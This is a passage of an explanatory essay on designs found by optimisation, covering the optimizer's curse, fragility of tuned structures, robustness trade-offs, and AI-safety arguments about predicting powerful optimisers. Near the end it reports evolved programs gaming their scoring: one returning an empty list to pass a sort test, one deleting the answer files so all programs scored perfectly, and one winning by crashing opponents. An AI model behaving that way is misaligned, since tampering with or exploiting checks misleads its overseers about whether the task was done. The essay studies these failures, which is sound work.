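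His remark can't apply to all three ways of understanding. Engineers can simulate these patterns, because the physics of radio waves in metal is well known. They could also flip one cell at a time and calculate which cells matter, but the result would probably not help them much. In a conventional layout, one piece splits the signal and another shifts its timing, so an engineer who knows what each does can change one and leave the rest alone. In a pattern of cells, the same metal may do several jobs at once. The group lacks a principle for drawing the next pattern by hand.

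Boing Boing also reports that the Princeton prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. This claim comes from Sengupta's account of his own designs in the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports another group's measurements of a similar device. A Doherty amplifier contains two amplifiers that share the work so that it stays efficient when the signal is weak. The group used neural networks and a genetic algorithm to design the combiner, the part that joins the two amplifiers. A combiner has to add their outputs, match them to the load, correct their timing and let each amplifier influence the other's load. The pattern of cells found by the search does all four in a single structure.

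The group built the amplifier and tested it between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz. At full output, it turned 51% to 63% of the supplied power into radio waves. At a quarter of full output, it turned 48% to 54% into radio waves, whereas a simple amplifier would typically lose about half its efficiency. This is good evidence that a layout of this kind works in real hardware. Showing that it beats a specialist's combiner would require a second amplifier with the same transistors and a conventional layout.

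### Gravitational-wave detectors simplified until people could explain them

The physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari went further than the Princeton group in trying to explain what their search found. They searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space as they pass. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these waves, sends laser light down two 4 km arms at right angles. A passing wave slightly lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the returning beams combine.

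An interferometric gravitational wave detector is an arrangement of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam). Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, avoided searching these one by one. They encoded the designs as a grid of beam splitters with mirrors all around them, and the search sets how much light each one lets through, along with other values such as distances and laser powers. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the search can move from one arrangement to another by changing numbers smoothly, and a gradient method can guide it. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 numbers to set.

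Their search program, Urania, keeps a pool of thousands of candidates. It picks better ones more often, adds a little random noise to each, and improves it with a gradient method. If the result is better, it replaces the original. The pool, the preference for good candidates and the noise all resemble an evolutionary algorithm, but Urania does not combine candidates, and most of the improvement comes from gradients. The strangeness of its designs therefore can't be peculiar to evolution. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

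The score was the detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, with penalties for putting too much laser power through the optics. With fewer frequencies, Urania produced useless detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the frequencies it tested.

Krenn and colleagues used Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, as their baseline. They tuned more than 50 of its settings for each purpose with gradient methods. This makes the comparison fairer, because a design that beats the tuned Voyager must have a better arrangement, not just better settings. The table shows the largest predicted gain in sensitivity for each purpose.

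| Purpose | Frequencies (Hz) | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20 to 5,000 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10 to 30 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200 to 1,000 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800 to 3,000 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

For the early black holes, most of the gain over the original Voyager disappears once Voyager has been tuned for the same job.

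The average gains are smaller than these maximums, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. But a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³) and should detect about 69 times as many events.

All of these are predictions from a simulator. Krenn and colleagues did not build any of the detectors, and nobody seems to have built one since. They published every design that beat the tuned Voyager. The paper usually gives the number as 50, though its breakdown by purpose adds up to 59.

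Krenn and colleagues explained three of the designs in detail, one each for general use, supernovae and neutron stars. They first used a program to find which parts mattered. It set each mirror or beam splitter to let through as much light as possible, then as little as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity hardly fell. This eliminated most of the lasers. The researchers then replaced groups of parts with simpler ones that did the same thing, and optimised the simplified design again.

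Krenn and colleagues found the same unusual way of feeding light into the arms in nearly all the designs they examined. LIGO shines one laser at a beam splitter at the corner of the L, which divides the light between the arms. In the new designs, lasers usually enter the arms from the side. The response to a gravitational wave is the same, but the general-purpose design needs only two 36-watt lasers where Voyager has one of 152 watts, and operators have one fewer quantity to control. Two separate lasers would have to be synchronized extremely precisely, which may be beyond current technology, so Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting the light of a single laser. Good designs share this arrangement, just as Deb and Srinivasan's good spring designs share a stiffness of 560, and a physicist can use it in a new design.

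The supernova detector contains a short cavity between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. Light pushes on the mirrors, the mirrors move, and their movement changes the light. Physicists already knew this effect, called an optical spring, but had applied it to detectors with LIGO's standard layout. Krenn and colleagues tested their explanation by giving all the mirrors infinite mass in the simulator, so that light could no longer move them. The comparison showed that the effect amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise by much less.

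The neutron-star detector was the least intuitive of the three. The simplified version that the researchers could explain is only half as sensitive as the one the search found.

Krenn and colleagues used their explanations of the designs to correct a fault. The main comparisons leave out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirror coatings. When they calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities. They knew what these cavities did, and that a longer cavity allows a wider beam, which averages out the jitter over more of the mirror. So they raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. In the general-purpose detector, most of the thermal noise comes from the long arms instead, so it will need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

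## Whether an optimised design holds up outside its test conditions

A design can perform worse than its score suggests simply because the search chose it for its high score. This can happen even when the score, unlike the one for Krenn's detectors, leaves nothing out.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose an engineer scores 1,000 designs, each with a true merit of 50 points. Every score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 48 and 52. The highest score will be about 56.5 on average. The engineer will therefore expect the winner to be about 6.5 points better than the rest, even though all the designs are equally good.

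Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even if each score is right on average, because choosing the highest score favours designs whose scores happened to be too high.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the formula behind such figures. If F(v) is the chance that one score falls below v, the chance that all n scores fall below v is F(v)ⁿ. With 1,000 designs, the median highest score is the value at which F(v)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5, so F(v) = 0.99931. For bell-shaped errors, that value is 3.2 standard deviations, or 6.4 points, above the mean. The average highest score is slightly higher, at 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The first three rows below use Smith and Winkler's figures.

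| Equally good designs | Average overstatement (standard deviations) | With an error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 9.7 |

Testing a thousand times as many designs, a million instead of a thousand, makes the overstatement only half as large again.

The winner's score is also too high on average when the designs differ in merit. Let W be the winner and B the design that is really the best. Then

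score(W) − merit(W) ≥ score(B) − merit(W) ≥ score(B) − merit(B)

The winning design, W, has the highest score, and design B has the highest merit, so W's score overstates its merit by at least as much as B's does. B's score is right on average, so W's overstatement must average zero or more.

The effect weakens as the designs become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three designs whose true merits were evenly spaced. When the spacing equalled one standard deviation of the error, the highest score belonged to the best design 73% of the time and was 0.54 standard deviations too high. They originally reported 0.22, but corrected the figure in 2007 because of a mistake in their simulation.

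The curse also biases comparisons with a baseline. The search selected the evolved spring layouts at Sandia for scoring highest out of many candidates, so their scores were more likely to be too high than too low. The symmetrical layout wasn't selected this way, and its score was as likely to be too low as too high. This may be one reason the evolved layouts' advantage shrank in the laboratory.

### How far to mark the winner down

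The winner may still be the best choice available, even if its score is too high. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate, meaning what the engineer would expect before seeing the score. If both the true merits and the errors are bell-shaped, the best estimate of a design's merit is

estimate = m + (score − m) × T² / (T² + E²)

where m is the average merit, T the standard deviation of the true merits and E the standard deviation of the errors. The correction pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls harder when the errors are large compared with the real differences. When all the designs are equally good, T is 0 and the estimate is always m. Here are the averages for the best of 1,000 designs, with an error of 2 points.

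| Standard deviation of true merit | Winner's score above the mean | Winner's true merit above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 11.6 |

In the last row, the score is only 2.9 points too high and the search has found a very good design.

The correction changes the estimates, but it can change their order only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose design J scores 10 points above the mean in a rough test with an error of 4 points, and design K scores 7 above it in a careful test with an error of 1. If the true merits have a standard deviation of 2, J's estimate is 10 × 4/20 = 2 points above the mean and K's is 7 × 4/5 = 5.6, so the engineer should choose K.

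Ben-Haim objects that the engineer has to get these distributions from somewhere. Testing some designs repeatedly gives E, and subtracting E² from the variance of all the scores gives T². This works for a random sample of designs, but an evolved population is not a random sample. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that a wrong prior leaves some of the bias. It also describes a simpler method of choosing the winner with one set of scores and estimating its merit from a second, independent set. The second score is right on average because it wasn't used to choose the winner. The bias returns if the engineer retests ten finalists and reports the best new score.

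### Errors that repeat every time

Averaging repeated tests reduces random error. The average of 16 scores has a quarter of the random error of a single score, so the top scorer among 1,000 equally good designs would appear only 1.6 points better than it is.

Many simulators give the same design the same score every time, so rerunning them doesn't reduce their errors. A simulator may overrate one design by 3 points and underrate another by 1 because its simplifications suit some shapes better than others. If these errors vary among 1,000 equally good designs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring design will appear about 6.5 points better than it is.

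Errors do less harm when all the designs share them. If an antenna simulator overrated every antenna by 1 dB, it would still rank them correctly. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always equal, the average overstatement is zero.

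Evolution can make a simulator's fixed errors worse than the calculation for 1,000 separate designs suggests, because similar designs tend to have similar errors. A design that scores well because of an error leaves offspring that share it, and some of them benefit from it even more. Feldt's brake programs reached nearly perfect scores this way. Running the same simulator again would have given the same scores, so an engineer needs a different simulator or a real test to detect such errors.

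### A column that can buckle in two ways

Optimisation can produce a fragile design even when the scoring is accurate. In 1972 the structural engineer J. M. T. Thompson (not the Adrian Thompson of the tone circuit) described how optimisation can make structures unstable, and he and G. W. Hunt wrote about the danger again in 1974.

*Mode Interaction in Structures* describes one of the first studies of the mechanism, by van der Neut. His model column has two flat plates, called flanges, held apart by thin webs. Under a heavy load, it can buckle overall, by bowing sideways along its whole length, or locally, when the flanges ripple.

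A simplified calculation shows why the best design on paper is one in which overall and local buckling happen at the same load. If the amount of metal is fixed and the flanges are always as far apart as they are wide, a wider column resists bowing better, and its overall buckling load rises as the square of the width. But its flanges are thinner, so its local buckling load falls as the fourth power of the width. If the two loads are equal at a width of 1, and both are 100 there, then at a width of 1.1 the overall load is 121 and the local load is 68. At a width of 0.9, the overall load is 81 and the local load is 152. The column fails at whichever load is lower, so a perfectly straight column is strongest at a width of 1.

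Real columns are never perfectly straight. *interaction of local and general buckling*, a slide on a website about buckling, explains what happens to a slightly bent one. The load bends it further, which puts extra compression on the inner side. That side ripples early and loses stiffness, so the column bends still more. For the two-flange column, the inner flange ripples at the load P that satisfies

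P × (1 + (2a/h) / (1 − P/P₁)) = P₂

where a is the initial bow at mid-height, h the distance between the flanges, P₁ the overall buckling load and P₂ the local one. Suppose a rippled flange keeps 40% of its stiffness. The column's resistance to bowing then drops to 2 × 0.4/(1 + 0.4), or 57% of its original value. A column that already carries more than 57% of its overall buckling load therefore collapses at once. The table compares the tuned column with one that is 6.5% narrower, whose local buckling load is 50% higher than its overall one.

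| Initial bow (share of the distance between flanges) | Collapse load, tuned column | Collapse load, narrower column |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87 |
| 0.5% | 90 | 86 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 80 |
| 5% | 73 | 75 |

A bow of half a percent reduces the tuned column's strength by a tenth and the narrower column's by less than 2%, but the tuned column is still stronger until the bow reaches about 2.5%. *Mode Interaction in Structures* likewise cautions that the so-called naive design may still be the best, even though imperfections erode its advantage. The main danger is trusting the figure of 100. An engineer who loaded the tuned column to 95 would seem to have a 5% margin, but a barely visible bend would make it collapse.

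Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, found similar fragility in simulated structures with many more parts. They designed a column from a grid of 1,504 possible bars to be as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material, while keeping its buckling load at least as high as that of the uniform starting design. They then added a sideways force equal to a thousandth of the main load.

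The optimised truss failed at 90% of its predicted buckling load. A version designed for twice the original buckling load failed at 88% of the prediction, and its foot gave way suddenly. The uniform design remained stable beyond its own predicted load. Versions with stiff joints, which can resist bending, lost only 1% to 2%.

The optimised trusses were still better than the uniform one in most respects. The second optimised truss was more than four times as stiff as the uniform truss and failed at a load of about 12.2 (in the paper's units), compared with a predicted buckling load of 6.9 for the uniform truss. However, it performed worse than predicted, which matters because engineers set safety margins from predictions.

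### Firebreaks in the wrong place

A structure may have unexpected construction defects, or the conditions it has to withstand may change unexpectedly. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle used a model of a forest to study such changes. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they use the title phrase for systems that withstand the disturbances their designers expected but are very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

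In their model, each cell of a 32-by-32 grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and some cells are more likely to be hit than others. If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

Planting more trees at random raises the yield only until most of them join into one connected mass, which a single spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle instead planted one tree at a time, each in the cell that would raise the expected yield most. This produced compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty cells, with a yield above 0.9. The patches were smaller where sparks were more likely.

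The trade-off is easy to calculate for a smaller, invented forest of 100 trees in a row, where firebreaks that take up no space separate ten patches. Each spark burns one whole patch. The owner expects 80% of sparks to hit the first 20 trees and 20% to hit the other 80. If each part is divided into five equal patches, the patches hold 4 trees in the first part and 16 in the second, and the average loss per spark is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 trees. With ten patches of 10 trees, the loss would be 10.

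If sparks are instead equally likely to hit any tree, the tuned forest loses 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 16 = 13.6 trees on average, while the evenly divided forest still loses 10. The tuned forest does worse because most sparks now land in its largest patches.

A missing firebreak also increases losses. Without the break between the last small patch and the first large one, the tuned forest's average loss under the expected sparks rises from 6.4 to 9.1. Carlson and Doyle contrast this sensitivity with random forests, in which a small change makes little difference. But the evenly divided forest, which is less closely tuned to the sparks, has the same weakness. Its average loss rises from 10 to 18 without the break between its first two patches.

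Carlson and Doyle say the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". They suggest that power grids, computer networks and living things have the same combination of strengths and weaknesses, but they support this with short examples rather than measurements.

Critics have also questioned their claim that optimisation explains why the sizes of many disasters follow a power law. Under a power law, an event ten times as large is always rarer by the same factor. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to obtain theirs. The objection concerns a later, generalised version of the model, and the forest can be fragile whether or not its fires follow a power law.

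The tuned forest is fragile only compared with a plan that relied less on knowing where sparks would fall. It loses 13.6 trees when sparks fall in a pattern it wasn't designed for, whereas a forest with no firebreaks would lose all 100 to any spark.

### What robustness costs

The most direct remedy is to score each design under several conditions. The forest's owner can calculate the loss for both patterns of sparks and move some firebreaks to the larger part.

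| Patches among the first 20 trees | Patches among the other 80 | Average loss, expected sparks | Average loss, even sparks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving one patch's worth of protection loses only 0.3 trees under the expected sparks and saves 1.9 when sparks are spread evenly. Each further move loses more trees and saves fewer. Small changes to a design near an optimum often have little effect on its score, so the first step towards robustness can reduce performance only slightly.

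Adrian Thompson applied this remedy to circuits after his tone circuit proved less reliable on another chip and at other temperatures. He tested each new candidate on several chips held at different temperatures, so a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip scored badly on the others. He and Layzell reported in 2000 that they had evolved a robust circuit this way. Such a search can still exploit unmodelled effects that are present on all the test chips. The method gives reason to expect that a circuit will work on similar chips within the tested temperature range, but it could still behave differently on a chip made by a different process.

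Engineers can also add small random changes to the simulator, as NASA's antenna group did. Suppose one antenna scores 100 if built perfectly and 60 if a joint is slightly out of place, while another scores 90 either way. If half of all antennas have a misplaced joint, the first averages 80, so the second is better.

However, random changes can bring back the optimiser's curse. If the program draws new changes for every test, some designs will score well because they got easy ones, and a search that always keeps its best design may keep a lucky design for many generations. Using the same changes for every candidate makes the comparison fair, but the search can tune its designs to that set, as Urania did when it had too few test frequencies. A final test with new random changes would catch both problems.

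Another remedy is to penalise sensitivity directly. Ferrari and Sigmund did this by adding requirements on how the structure behaves just after it starts to buckle. The optimiser spread the material over about twice as many bars, and the truss then carried its full predicted load despite the sideways force. Its predicted buckling load was also almost four times that of the uniform design. But it deformed 20.5% more under ordinary loads than a truss designed for stiffness alone, and the version with stiff joints deformed 37.4% more.

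Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, penalised variation in strength. They designed a shallow dome of 24 bars, which could be thicker or thinner as long as the total volume of material stayed the same. For each design, they simulated many domes with small random errors in shape and calculated the load at which each would buckle. The score was

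score = α × (mean / largest mean) − (1 − α) × (standard deviation / largest standard deviation)

where α sets the importance of strength compared with consistency. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Design | Mean buckling load | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dome, all bars equal | 15,761 | 3,232 | 9,298 |
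| Consistency only (α = 0) | 11,056 | 1,901 | 7,254 |
| Equal weights (α = 0.5) | 17,319 | 3,167 | 10,986 |
| Mean strength only (α = 1) | 22,728 | 4,760 | 13,208 |

The dome designed only for mean strength looks safer for most purposes than the dome with equal weights, which Liu and his colleagues recommend because it has a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation than the original. When both domes are two standard deviations below their respective means, the one designed only for mean strength is still stronger. The order reverses only at about 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to about one dome in 3,000 if the strengths follow a bell curve.

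The penalty has this effect because it counts unusually strong domes against a design as well as unusually weak ones. An engineer who worries about collapse could instead score each design by the load that 99% or 99.9% of its domes would survive. Estimating such rare failures takes more simulations, and robust scoring already needs many. Liu and his colleagues found 128 imperfect domes per design accurate enough in a simple test, and at that number, scoring 1,000 designs takes 128,000 simulations.

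### Failures that human designers share

Some of these failures get worse as the search gets stronger. A person who sketches ten layouts and picks the highest scorer also faces the optimiser's curse, but with 1,000 candidates of equal merit the overstatement is about twice as large. Strong optimisation also removes spare strength that doesn't raise the score, which is how a column ends up with two equal buckling loads. Methods other than evolution can do this too. Ferrari and Sigmund used a gradient method, and the tuned column above needed only a short calculation.

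A design can also fail because the fitness function omits a requirement. When Ferrari and Sigmund optimised a truss only for stiffness, its buckling load was 84% lower than the uniform truss's. The simulator could calculate buckling, but the score did not include it. A weaker search might have stopped at a less extreme design, but the proper fix was to add a buckling requirement. A human engineer would probably have included one without being asked, because engineers know that slender columns buckle.

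Human designs are just as vulnerable when the designer's model of the world omits something. Draim's constellation, which came from a geometric proof rather than a search, is one example. Another is the evenly divided forest, which anyone could plan by hand and which depends on every one of its firebreaks.

When an evolved design performs worse under new conditions, engineers can often find the cause by testing the conventional baseline under the same conditions. If the baseline loses as much performance, the search is probably not the cause. If only the evolved design fails, they can add the new condition to the score and run the search again. If the new search finds a design that handles the condition and performs almost as well as the old one, the problem was in the original score. If every design that handles the condition is much worse, the requirements conflict, and a human designer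 would face the same trade-off.

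## What can be predicted about a system found by optimisation

Engineers can add a condition to a score only if somebody thinks of it. Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that nobody can predict what a powerful search will produce, and they cite evolved designs as evidence.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. For examples, he refers readers to the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses Thompson's tone circuit and Layzell's oscillator in a passage on "tool AI", software that would pursue no goals of its own and that people would use like a calculator. He warns that a strong enough search may meet the stated criterion in a way nobody intended.

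None of these works sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Searches have surprised the people who set them up.
2. They did so because human habits of design do not limit them.
3. Stronger searches will therefore surprise people more.
4. People who can't foresee the form of a solution can't vouch for its effects.

If all four hold, nobody can vouch for what a powerful optimiser produces.

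Yampolskiy proves by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any person. Someone who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. But a person can predict some decisions without being able to make them all. For example, a weak chess player can often predict that a champion will take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

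He also cites Rice's theorem, under which no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. But engineers rarely need a procedure that works for every program. An evolutionary algorithm run again with the same random numbers on the same machine will normally return the same design. The practical difficulty is predicting the design without running the search, which engineers use because they can't work out the design beforehand.

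### How often searches surprise people

The 90 stories that researchers sent Lehman and colleagues can't support the paper's conclusion that surprises are common, because nobody counted the searches that returned what everyone expected. Those 90 surprises would make up 9% of the total if the researchers had run 1,000 searches between them, but 0.09% if they had run 100,000. Lehman and colleagues themselves suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience surprises.

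The anecdotes overstate how often surprises occur, but ordinary papers don't show the true rate either. They understate it because researchers usually fix the fault behind a surprise, run the search again and report only the final version.

Some searches end in familiar designs. Koza's search produced a filter design that dates from 1917, and Sanders's placed two satellites within about three degrees of where the European Space Agency flies them.

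Whether a result is surprising also depends on who is predicting it. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. If a uniform tower 10 metres tall topples without slipping, its centre ends up 5 metres to one side, which gives an average speed of half a metre a second. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

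Anyone who knows this story will check for falling towers in the next experiment. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about such results but are still surprised by what happens in new simulators.

The argument about AI doesn't depend on surprises being frequent, since one could be enough if it did great harm. But nobody knows how often they occur, and a low rate would matter to anyone deciding how much testing a system needs.

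### Whose habits shape the design

Any habits that show in an evolved design come from the people who set up the search, because they choose the encoding. NASA's antenna group got a bent wire when its encoding allowed bends, and a regular row of crossed rods when its encoding allowed only crossed rods.

Some odd features come directly from such choices. Peter Krcah evolved a simulated swimming creature with a small fin on its back that seemed to do nothing. His mutation rule could shrink a body part but never remove one. The fin had been a large block early in the creature's evolution, and when it began to get in the way, mutations shrank it and moved it aside. Someone who had read the mutation rule could have predicted that creatures would carry shrunken leftover parts, though probably not where on the body.

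Searches can also produce familiar forms that nobody specified. Cheney's soft robots evolved pairs of opposing muscles, and stiff supports like bones that allowed long, thin limbs. One robot moved rather like a galloping horse. The materials were nothing like an animal's, but the robots faced a similar mechanical problem, so knowledge of animals would have helped predict the solution.

A search lacks the knowledge that experts never write down. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to discover something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search put all the atoms at the same point. No physicist would have considered this, so nobody had excluded it from the model of the forces between atoms. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

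The second premise is therefore true in a narrower form, which is that surprises are likely where the encoding and the score permit designs that experts rule out without saying so. Engineers can look for these designs before a run, for example by asking what the encoding can represent that no colleague would draw.

### Why some forms are likelier than others

An encoding is a rule that turns inputs into designs, and even a broad one makes some designs more likely than others. In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis described simplicity bias, in which random inputs to such a rule produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones.

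Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, use the result in the form of an upper limit:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a × K(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x. K(x) is the complexity of x, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. Researchers have to estimate K(x). The constants a and b depend on the rule.

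An invented encoding shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a string of 30 bits contains instructions for building a shape. A simple shape needs only the first 10 bits, which include an instruction to stop, so the other 20 can take any value. One random string in 1,024 (2¹⁰) produces that shape. A complex shape needs 25 particular bits, so only one string in about 34 million (2²⁵) produces it. Random strings therefore produce the simple shape about 33,000 times as often.

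*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists three conditions for simplicity bias: many possible outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a simple rule connecting them. The three-number encoding for satellites fails the second condition. Almost every string gives a different constellation, so a random string is no more likely to produce an evenly spaced constellation than any particular uneven one. The antenna group's construction commands fit this condition better, since many sequences of turns point the wire in the same direction. Simplicity bias may therefore help predict some evolved shapes but not others.

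Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis tested the limit on three rules small enough to try every input. One was the folding of short RNA molecules, in which many sequences fold into the same structure. Complex outputs had low probability under all three rules. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) applies the idea to one-dimensional dynamical systems and cites work by Johnston, Dingle and colleagues on how symmetry and simplicity emerge in evolution.

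But the formula sets only a maximum on an output's probability, and many simple outputs are also rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* says that researchers do not fully understand which systems show the bias towards simple outputs. The formula also applies to random inputs, before any selection, so a complex design can still win if the search reaches it and it scores better.

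Where the bias does apply, a simple design isn't necessarily the one people want. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. For example, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was once used to fix a program for sorting numbers. The test checked whether the output was in order, and the evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A programmer looking for loopholes could start with the simplest output that would pass.

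### Whether stronger searches surprise people more

The opposite of the third premise is true of the score. Two solvers that both find the best possible design for the same problem must report the same score. Williams Rogers and colleagues proved that the longest gap for their Seattle constellation could be cut to 22 minutes but no further, so any other perfect solver would also report 22 minutes. A weak search might return 25 minutes or 50. Similarly, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, while a game between two beginners can end in a draw or a win for either side.

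The form of the design is harder to predict. Perfect solvers must agree on it too, unless more than one design achieves the best score. Richard Lenski and his colleagues evolved small self-copying programs that could earn a reward for checking whether two numbers were equal. The ability evolved in about half of the populations, and each time the program did it differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions. From these results, someone repeating the experiment could estimate the chance of success at about a half, but could not predict which program would evolve.

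A stronger search is more likely to surprise people when the score has a loophole. Suppose one random design in a million exploits a fault in the simulator. A search that tests 1,000 random designs has a 0.1% chance of finding one. If it tests five million, as many as Singh's team evaluated, the chance is over 99%. So engineers can't assume a score has no loophole just because a weak search didn't find one.

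Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise from the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. The evolved designs don't fit this rule well, because the algorithm that produced Sims's falling towers was far less intelligent than Sims. Yampolskiy also quotes a better explanation from the online encyclopedia Arbital, which is that a less capable system can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

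### Vouching for a design nobody foresaw

Engineers can test a design they didn't foresee. Nobody predicted the bends in the Space Technology 5 antenna, but measurements at Goddard showed how much power it sent in each direction. The fourth premise leaves out the time between finding a design and using it, when engineers can run such tests.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar point about AI in 2012, in an essay quoted in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book. He distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action. By this definition, the searches that produced the antennas and trusses were tools.

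Bostrom objects that a person who follows a harmful plan can cause the same damage as a machine that carries it out. How much this matters depends on how much inspection can reveal. Inspection revealed a lot about the 20-metre lens but little about Thompson's circuit.

Tests have a similar limit, since they provide evidence only about what they measure. The sorting test measured whether the output was in order, but not whether the numbers were still there. However many requirements engineers add, a design will still have some effects that nobody has scored or checked.

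A test also has to be one that the design can't alter. This is a risk with programs, though not with an antenna in a test chamber. In another experiment with evolved programs, researchers stored the correct answers in text files and scored each program by how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and the test then gave every program full marks because there was nothing to compare the output with.

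### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A system's effects may be predictable even when its actions are not. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky isn't a strong enough player to tell the two men's styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. Yet he can predict that Kasparov will win.

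An observer can predict that Kasparov will probably win a chess game without being able to predict his moves. Suppose he makes 40 moves in a game, and the observer thinks three moves are plausible each time. That allows 3⁴⁰ sequences, about 12 billion billion, and the observer has no idea which will occur, but can still give Kasparov a 90% chance of winning. This prediction can be tested over many games. If Kasparov won only 50 out of 100, the observer would have been badly wrong.

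Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport, even though he can't predict any of the turns. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another district and took a completely different route. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general claim that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

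One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that this is not strange. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room at about 20 degrees, and its owner can predict that without knowing when the heating will switch on. If anything, the objection makes the method more useful, because it shows that the system only has to correct its course towards a known target and need not be intelligent.

Yudkowsky says his prediction works because he knows Kasparov's goal and expects him to be strong enough to reach it. Predictions about any system found by optimisation depend on the same two conditions, which are hard to meet.

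- The predictor must know the goal that the system actually pursues. Feldt wanted a smooth landing, but his search worked towards a low recorded force. Someone who knew only what Feldt wanted would have predicted the wrong thing.
- The system must be able to reach the goal in the situation at hand. Kasparov's record is evidence about chess and says little about poker.
- The goal must settle the effect that the predictor cares about. Knowing that the friend will reach the airport doesn't tell a passenger whether he will speed.

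A student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997 shows that people can correctly predict that an optimised system will succeed but be wrong about how. The programs played noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, where five in a row wins. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many matches by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The competition rewarded winning by any means its software allowed, so someone could have correctly predicted that a strong entry would win and still been wrong to expect it to win by getting five in a row.

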